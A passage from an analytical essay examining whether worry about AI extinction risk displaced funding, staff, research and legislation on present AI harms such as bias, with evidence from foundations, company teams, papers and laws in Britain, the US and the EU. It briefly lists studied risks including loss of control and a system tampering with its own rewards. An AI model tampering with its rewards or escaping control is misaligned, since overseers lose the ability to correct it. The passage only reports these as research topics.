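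Ford gave both organisations more in August 2023, after the warnings about extinction had been widely reported. The Algorithmic Justice League received $1.33 million over three years and DAIR received $1.1 million over two. The MacArthur Foundation also gave more to AI for the People, a group concerned with racial justice, than it had in 2021. These grants don't suggest that the warnings drove donors away, although foundations can take months to approve a grant and may have begun considering these before the warnings. The amounts were still small by comparison with Irving's new organisation, which received more than a hundred times as much from Coefficient Giving as DAIR received from Ford in 2023.

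Larger pledges followed. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest but set no timetable. On 14 October 2025, Omidyar Network (2025) announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative that it co-chairs with the MacArthur Foundation. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes the aim as giving people a stake in the future of AI.

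Six of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI had joined the 2023 pledge, so the two sums may overlap. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* describes the $500 million as "new investments", but a promise to spend over five years is weaker evidence than a payment. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* covers an early part of the spending. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, the foundations make some grants separately and others together.

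Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a fifth of what the listed safety funders gave in 2025 and about an eighteenth of what they expected to give in 2026. This comparison understates funding for work on present harms because it leaves out other foundations and university budgets. But Humanity AI also covers education and the arts, so not all of its money will go to the harms that Gebru and Buolamwini study.

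### Whether donors chose between the two

Direct displacement would mean that a foundation moved grant money from a group like DAIR to a group like Irving's, or at least considered both and chose his. Ford's and MacArthur's grants in 2023 show an increase instead. None of Humanity AI's ten founders is among the eleven safety funders, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the large safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have long been in the field. AI's new prominence hasn't yet brought in much money from newly worried people.

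The main alternatives to Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are causes outside AI. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the foundation directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, so AI safety received about a third. The foundation also planned to give more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. The founders of Humanity AI fund other causes too. Mellon mainly supports the arts and humanities, and Lumina supports education after high school, so their AI grants may take money from those causes.

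The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, is a better place to look for a choice between safety and present harms. From 2019 to 2021 it invited proposals for research on fairness in AI, with Amazon paying part of the cost. In 2023 it opened a two-year, $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The safety programme appears to have replaced the fairness one, but the NSF had planned the fairness programme to last three years, and there's no public sign that it would have continued otherwise. Open Philanthropy's contribution shows how an outside donor can influence a public agency's priorities by sharing the cost.

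Separate donors also don't rule out indirect displacement. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and wants more of them. A newly rich donor worried about AI might have supported DAIR if Coefficient Giving's advisers hadn't reached them first. Safety organisations can also gain attention by spending their grants on courses, reports and lobbying, without taking money from anyone else. The widening funding gap therefore matters even if no donor has moved from one field to the other.

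### Ethics and safety teams

Between 2020 and 2026, several large companies broke up teams that worked on present harms, and OpenAI broke up three teams that worked on its long-term mission or the risks of advanced AI.

| Date | Company and team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Its two leaders, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, left after disputes with Google |
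| November 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Elon Musk dismissed almost the whole team |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Microsoft dismissed the remaining members |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Most members moved to work on generative AI products |
| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Google moved most members to its trust and safety staff |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Both leaders resigned and OpenAI spread the work across other teams |
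| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Its leader resigned and the other members moved |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Its leader took a new role and the other members moved |

Gebru's dispute was over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the energy use, biases and misleading fluency of large language models. Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. When Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, it accused her of moving confidential files outside the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Neither explanation involved making room for safety research. Google also said in 2021 that it would double its responsible AI research staff to 200.

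The Microsoft case is the best documented. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft later dismissed those seven while cutting 10,000 jobs. In a recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, a manager told the team that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. By his account, the team was losing out to product work.

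This case also connects the acceleration claim to the displacement claim. If safety researchers helped OpenAI build those models sooner, they added to the commercial pressure on Microsoft's ethics team. Safety research could then have set back work on present harms even if nobody at Microsoft had ever talked about extinction.

Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 of its employees worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full time. Around the same time, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that the long-term safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had 20 to 80 members in total. The comparison is loose because "responsible AI" at Microsoft includes some safety work, but there were too few long-term safety jobs in 2023 to have replaced many ethics jobs.

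Elon Musk, who cut Twitter's ethics team, was also one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction. But he was cutting about half of all Twitter's staff, and he said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. He didn't replace the ethics team with a long-term safety team. Meta said that moving its researchers closer to product development would help it build responsible AI. That may be true, but the move also gave product managers more control over the researchers.

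The most suspicious timing was at Google, which broke up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024. That team had reviewed new products against the company's AI principles. The next month, Google DeepMind announced a new organisation for AI safety and alignment. Displacement would produce this pattern, but Google said that nobody in the old team lost a job and that most of them joined the staff who deal with abuse of Google's services. No public evidence shows that DeepMind took over the old team's posts or budget.

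OpenAI's long-term safety staff made complaints similar to those of Microsoft's ethicists. In July 2023 the company promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It closed the team ten months later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left. OpenAI described the closure as a way to integrate the team's work more deeply into the company's research.

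No ethics post is known to have been lost to a safety post. There is no documented case of a company cutting an ethics post and using the money for a safety post, or of a manager giving long-term risk as the reason for a cut. Companies seem much more likely to have made the cuts to save money or release products faster, which put anyone whose job was to raise objections at risk.

Dismissals are easier to trace than jobs that were never created. If a company advertised for an alignment researcher where it would once have sought a fairness specialist, newspapers would not report the change. Young researchers may also choose fields with more funding. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries to attract talent. It also supports MATS, a training programme that says 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Some of these alumni might otherwise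 have studied discrimination, but nobody seems to have surveyed them about this.

### Safety and ethics at research conferences

Published papers can show some of these choices. In the co-authorship study described earlier, Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 of 102,329 conference papers as safety, 2,959 as ethics and 609 as mixed. The two fields were therefore almost the same size at these conferences over 2020 to 2025 as a whole, although one was receiving far more money from philanthropists by the end. The sample somewhat favours ethics because it includes that field's two main conferences but not safety researchers' preprints.

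If safety research displaced ethics research, the number of ethics papers could fall while safety papers multiply. However, the count of papers about race described earlier rose. Displacement could also involve ethics researchers changing fields. Roytburg and Miller's large mixed category of authors would include anyone who wrote about fairness in 2021 and deception in 2024. They treat such people as links between the fields, but some may have left one field for the other. Sorting each author's papers by date would show how many moved and in which direction.

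Some of Roytburg and Miller's evidence for a deep divide between safety and ethics research is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors. Chains of five or fewer steps are better evidence of separation. They connect 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels, which is a real difference, though not a huge one. If few established researchers move between the fields, the fields probably compete more for newcomers than for each other's members.

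### Peer-reviewed work on current systems

*AI Safety for Everyone*, the review of 383 papers mentioned earlier, is evidence that concern about extinction hasn't taken over the academic study of safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh began with 2,666 papers from two databases and another 117 found through the references of influential work. They sorted those they kept into eight types of risk, from most to least common:

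1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring, including systems that people can't understand
3. systems built to the wrong specification
4. lack of control, including goals that conflict with human preferences
5. unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
6. attacks designed to fool a system
7. conditions that change after training
8. undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own rewards

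The few papers that directly discuss extinction are in the last and smallest group. If worry about superintelligence had pushed out research on current systems, that group should be large or growing at the expense of the others. It was neither when Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search in November 2023, but most of the money described above arrived later.

But a paper about current systems isn't necessarily about present harms. For example, making an image classifier less sensitive to mislabelled photographs would not have given the Dutch parents a fair hearing. None of the eight types is discrimination or the exploitation of workers, and the review excluded papers whose findings applied only to one use of AI, which could rule out a study of a single benefits system. The review is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that safety research is all speculation than against the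 claim that it neglects the people AI systems have hurt.

### What AI companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) contains the most worrying figures for people concerned about present harms. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, a category broad enough to include ethics.

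They then searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects that matter once a product is in use. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with any of them. The table shows the number of papers, with each institution credited according to its share of the authors.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
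| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, the kind of danger that Adam Raine's death later brought to public attention. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderating or filtering a system's output. Strauss and colleagues also found that companies' work on alignment and testing had grown while their attention to bias had declined, leaving research on ethics and bias almost entirely to universities.

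This is what displacement would look like inside a company. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on the model itself as the source of danger, with less attention to how people use it. Commercial incentives are easy to believe as a cause, because publishing evidence of harm may help someone sue the company. The case for ideology rests mainly on the origins of alignment research, which don't show why a manager in 2024 approved one project and rejected another. One of their main examples, OpenAI's decision to let its image generator depict real people, is better evidence of commercial motives.

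Their definition of alignment also includes making a system functional and helpful. Much of the growth in "alignment" papers could therefore be ordinary product development, such as the work on InstructGPT. Each paper could have only one category, so some studies of sycophancy counted as alignment, even though sycophancy is a present problem for anyone who relies on a chatbot's advice. The totals overstate the separation between safety work and work on present harms.

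The universities' figures are also hard to explain by ideology alone. Their researchers don't sell chatbots, and most don't work for safety organisations, yet they devoted only a slightly larger share of their output to these subjects. Strauss and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that outsiders can't get the data. Companies can see how millions of people use their products, but they share little of this with independent researchers and have good reasons not to publish it themselves. The study recommends giving outside researchers access to those records. Omidyar Network, one of the leaders of Humanity AI, helped to fund it.

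Comparing companies could help separate the two causes. If worry about extinction reduces research on bias, such research should have fallen further at Anthropic and OpenAI, where that worry had more influence, than at Microsoft and Meta, after allowing for how quickly each company brought products to market. Five companies are too few for a firm answer, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, has no earlier record to compare. But if bias research fell as far at Meta as at OpenAI, it would be hard to blame the decline on worry about extinction.

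## Evidence from legislation and government institutions

On the whole, laws about catastrophe have not replaced laws about present harms. Since 2023 legislators have acted on sexual deepfakes, chatbots that talk to suicidal teenagers and dismissals decided by software, while the most ambitious American bill on catastrophic risk failed. Worry about catastrophe had its clearest effect on the agenda of one international summit. Governments later dropped bias from the work of some institutions and postponed rules against it, but the people who made those decisions talked about security, growth and competitiveness rather than extinction.

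### The Bletchley summit

The UK government, under Rishi Sunak, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms at every scale from individuals to whole nations. The summit, which the government limited to about 100 participants, had a narrower focus, mainly misuse of the most capable models, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government thought existing international processes and domestic policy could deal better with misinformation, bias and mass automation.

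Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and several trade union confederations, called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) gives their examples of existing harms, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or facing unfair loan checks because of a postcode. The signatories objected to the guest list as well as the subject, because the companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected had little say.

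Some critics also objected to the word "frontier". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, complained that the term excluded existing models from regulation and attention, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. That was true of the AI companies' definition, which covered only models more capable than any then available. The government's definition also included models that matched the best existing ones, so it covered GPT-4, but it still left out most ordinary software of the kind that harmed the Dutch families.

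The summit's programme supports the critics, since four of the eight roundtables on the first day were about risks and only one of those four was about harms to society. The discussions were less one-sided, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would escape human control. The group on society described an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", and wanted clearer rules on how existing privacy and liability law applied to AI. But the chair's statement, published by the UK government, described misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing".

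Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus by comparing the Bletchley summit to a climate summit, which naturally gives more time to global warming than to habitat loss. The comparison works for police use of facial recognition, which is mostly a matter for national law, but less well for hiring software and chatbots, since companies sell the same products in many countries.

The defence also depends on whether those other processes dealt with bias, and in Britain they did little about it. The government's white paper on AI regulation gave existing regulators a set of principles, including fairness, but no new powers. In 2025 Parliament loosened the restrictions on decisions made entirely by computers. The summit doesn't explain this light approach, though, because the government had settled on its policy before extinction became a prominent subject. The white paper came out in March 2023,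 the same month as the pause letter.

British legislation since then doesn't fit the displacement claim well either. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised both binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. In 2025, Parliament passed an act that made creating such images a crime and also loosened the rules on automated decisions. Parliament has not passed the rules for the most powerful models.

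### From AI safety to AI security

Sunak also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He said it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

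Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. He told Parliament in a written statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the 2025 change did little to reduce work on bias, because the institute had never done much of it, despite Sunak's promise. Any displacement would then have happened in 2023, when people worried about extreme risks were setting the institute up. But The Independent reported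 that the institute's remit before the renaming had included AI's wider effects on society, so it seems to have given up at least some of its responsibilities.

Kyle presented the 2025 change as a way to protect the public, win confidence in AI and help the economy grow, so fear of extinction is a poor explanation for it. He also announced a team to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. The institute therefore took on more work on these present harms at the same time as it ruled out work on bias.

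Unlike fraud, which criminals commit, bias may come from the government's own systems. Before the Bletchley summit, Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group had said that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decisions. Nobody has shown that ministers dropped bias as a topic to avoid embarrassment, but they had more to lose from an investigation of benefits software than from one of fraudsters.

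International politics probably mattered as well. Three days before the renaming, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's closing statement that week. In June, the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute, replacing "safety" with "standards and innovation".

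The renamed AI Security Institute continued much of the work valued by people worried about catastrophe, although they lost the favourable word "safety" from its name. It now describes its mission as helping governments understand "the risks posed by advanced AI". Discrimination, which other people wanted it to examine, is no longer in its remit. This is some evidence for the version of the displacement claim about the meaning of "safe", because the narrow meaning gave ministers a respectable way to keep one part of the field and drop another.

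### Fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI.

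Deborah Raji told Politico that the focus on extinction would steer legislators away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licences would entrench the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress had to choose between these concerns because he believed it would deal with AI once and then stop paying attention.

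Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that it didn't select fellows for their belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants needn't hold any particular view. Some fellows had little to do with AI legislation. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law about computer chips. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described the influence as covert, though Horizon listed many of the placements on its website.

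The evidence of influence is better for Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Alstott wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He later testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony at that hearing "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND said its funders couldn't influence its conclusions.

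The network clearly had access and helped to frighten at least one senator, but Congress never passed a licensing law. When Schumer and his three colleagues published their plan for AI legislation in May 2024, its most prominent recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. The plan disappointed people who wanted rules against discrimination and offered little to people who wanted licences. Congress may have had only one chance to legislate on AI, and the senators with Horizon fellows proposed using much of it to compete with China.

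### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park AI summit. The order dealt with both the risks of advanced AI and present harms. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and in it Biden wrote that AI had deepened discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare", according to the official text on GovInfo.

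Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements that the order placed on federal bodies. Only 23 concerned safety standards, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Another 21 concerned hiring AI experts into government. Civil rights and consumer protection also had many requirements. By this count, concern about catastrophic risks had not kept present harms out of the order.

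The order's deadlines give the critics more support. In the section on safety, 90 per cent of requirements had a deadline, compared with 64 per cent in the section on civil rights and 50 per cent in those on workers and privacy. Stanford HAI had found with earlier orders that agencies were considerably more likely to complete tasks that had deadlines, or at least to show publicly that they had. Some civil rights requirements reasonably had no deadline because agencies had to meet them every year, but busy officials would still have had more reason to start with safety.

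Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* records that his administration also rescinded the budget office's memo on how agencies should manage their own use of AI. A replacement in April kept some requirements for testing and human oversight.

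In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risks, and for testing frontier models for dangers to national security. Britain had also kept its focus on security while dropping fairness. The US administration's hostility to diversity programmes explains its choice much better than fear of extinction, which its leading figures mostly dismissed.

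### Laws in California and Congress

California has legislated on both kinds of harm, and its record can be compared with what Congress has done.

| Measure | Main subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated decision tools | Shelved, August 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophes caused by the most expensive models | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| Federal Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes | Signed, May 2025 |
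| California SB 53 | Disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risks | Signed, September 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots, suicide and children | Signed, October 2025 |
| California SB 7 | Automated decisions about workers | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| California law on auditing | Audits of AI | Became law, September 2026 |
| California law on dismissals | Dismissals decided by AI alone | Became law, September 2026 |

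SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and pay for outside audits, to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it left out smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. He was also worried about the burden on California's AI companies. His first reason is close to what critics of the focus on catastrophe say.

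The best Californian case for displacement also comes from the summer of 2024. While SB 1047 was on its way to the governor, the legislature was considering AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by software used in important decisions. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, shelved it at the end of August after amendments had narrowed it to employment. SB 1047 received far more publicity, and it may have occupied people who might otherwise have campaigned for AB 2930. But business groups had opposed AB 2930 for reasons unrelated to SB 1047, and California's legislature sends its governor about a thousand bills a year, so it could have passed both.

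In 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker version of the earlier bill on catastrophic risk. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. Two weeks later, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children to take breaks. It also lets people harmed by violations sue.

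On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone. He objected that it would burden businesses that used harmless tools. By September 2026, California had a law on dismissals decided by AI alone. SB 53, the law on catastrophic risks that Newsom signed the same autumn as the veto, doesn't seem to have caused the year's delay for workers.

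Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 with only two votes against it in the House of Representatives. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real or made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has passed nothing comparable on catastrophic risk or on discrimination by software.

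Some present harms are therefore much easier to legislate against than others. Laws about children and sexual images protect sympathetic victims and have few open opponents, while a law against biased hiring software has to overcome opposition from the employers who use it. People rejected by such software compete for legislators' sympathy both with people worried about extinction and with parents whose teenager has died, and the parents are probably the stronger competitors.

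Both camps also opposed a 2025 proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The proposal could have blocked rules on both catastrophic risks and discrimination. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it after child-safety campaigners, artists, state officials and people worried about advanced AI objected.

### The European delay

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for risky uses and for general-purpose models. The rules for "high-risk" uses, in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and public benefits, require good data, human oversight and records that investigators can examine. Developers of general-purpose models must respect copyright and describe their training data, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce severe risks.

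Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these rules and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. A family accused by a benefits algorithm, for example, will wait 16 months longer for these protections. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026 as planned, so it can already fine OpenAI.

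Companies and politicians concerned about competitiveness led the calls for delay, even though the delay looks like displacement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay, complaining that unclear and overlapping rules were holding Europe back. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause the month before. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank and author of an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, said the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks.

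The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and also gave a practical reason. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but the committees writing them were far behind schedule. Digital rights groups strongly opposed the proposal. Nobody prominent argued that the EU should postpone protection against discrimination to focus on the risk of extinction.

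The companies had also asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models, but they didn't get it. Someone who suspects displacement can therefore still ask why those rules went ahead when the others didn't. Part of the reason is that only a few companies build such models, while thousands sell or use high-risk systems. Another is that the code of practice for general-purpose models was ready in July 2025.

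Concern about catastrophe may have drawn experts to work on the code. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about extinction, chaired one of the groups that drafted it, and safety organisations sent detailed comments. The standards for high-risk systems attracted less outside help. If some of the experts who worked on the code would otherwise have worked on the standards, their choice contributed only a little to the delay, because the standards had to suit everything from medical devices to exam marking and would probably have been late anyway.

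The Omnibus also contains new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had caused an international outcry by turning photographs of real women into sexualised pictures. European legislators responded to this harm in the same law that postponed protections against other present harms. These choices suggest that they wanted to relieve companies of expensive duties and stop an obvious abuse, not that they were mainly worried about extinction.

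### Time, money and witnesses

A count of laws can't show how much time legislators spent on each, whether anyone enforces them, or whom committees invited to speak. If a parliament spent a year debating catastrophic risks from AI and passed nothing while a discrimination bill waited, the count would include neither the debate nor the delay.

The content of official documents is a somewhat better measure. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. They used a language model's ratings of how fully each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. Security weaknesses and unreliable performance received more coverage than most socioeconomic and environmental harms. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more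 than a few sentences.

They compared this coverage with the opinions of 272 experts, who rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5:

gap = (vulnerability − 1) / 4 − share of documents

The share is the proportion of documents mentioning a risk that also mention the sector. If experts rate health care 4 out of 5 for privacy violations, the first term is 0.75. If 30 per cent of the documents that mention privacy violations also mention health care, the gap is 0.45. Most gaps are positive because no sector appears in every document, so the gaps are useful mainly for comparing sectors. Hung and colleagues found that finance and health care received less coverage than the experts' ratings suggested, while national security and public administration received a lot.

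These results don't divide neatly into present and future harms. Interactions between many AI systems, a fairly futuristic danger, were among the neglected risks. MIT also tallied the larger collection from which these documents came. Privacy and lack of transparency were among the most covered risks, and environmental harm and the concentration of power were among the least. "Governance failure" also ranked near the top, but MIT's *AI Governance Map* warns that this result is unreliable because the language model didn't understand the category well enough. Neither analysis shows whether coverage of one risk fell as coverage of another rose. Both leave out general laws against discrimination or fraud, which also apply when someone uses AI.

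The nine closed Senate meetings on AI that Schumer held in late 2023 give some indication of how legislators used their time. Their subjects included work, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright. Only the eighth, where Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom), was mainly about "doomsday scenarios". Bender and Hanna criticise that meeting fairly, but their account of it gives a misleading picture of the series. Technology executives dominated the first and most publicised meeting, so the critics have a better case about who had the senators' attention than about what the meetings covered.

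Budgets are stronger evidence for the critics. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help existing regulators, which it expected to deal with bias, prepare for AI. Those regulators can also spend part of their ordinary budgets on AI, so the real difference is smaller than tenfold. But the government provided much more new money for testing frontier models than for investigating how employers and public offices used AI.

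Nobody seems to have measured legislative time, enforcement spending and invitations to testify in a single study, or compared them before and after the warnings of 2023. Much of the material is public, so researchers could classify committee hearings by subject and witnesses by employer. They could then check whether hearings on discrimination or benefits software declined more in committees that discussed the risk of extinction than in those that didn't. Meetings like Schumer's would be harder to include because he closed them to journalists and the public.
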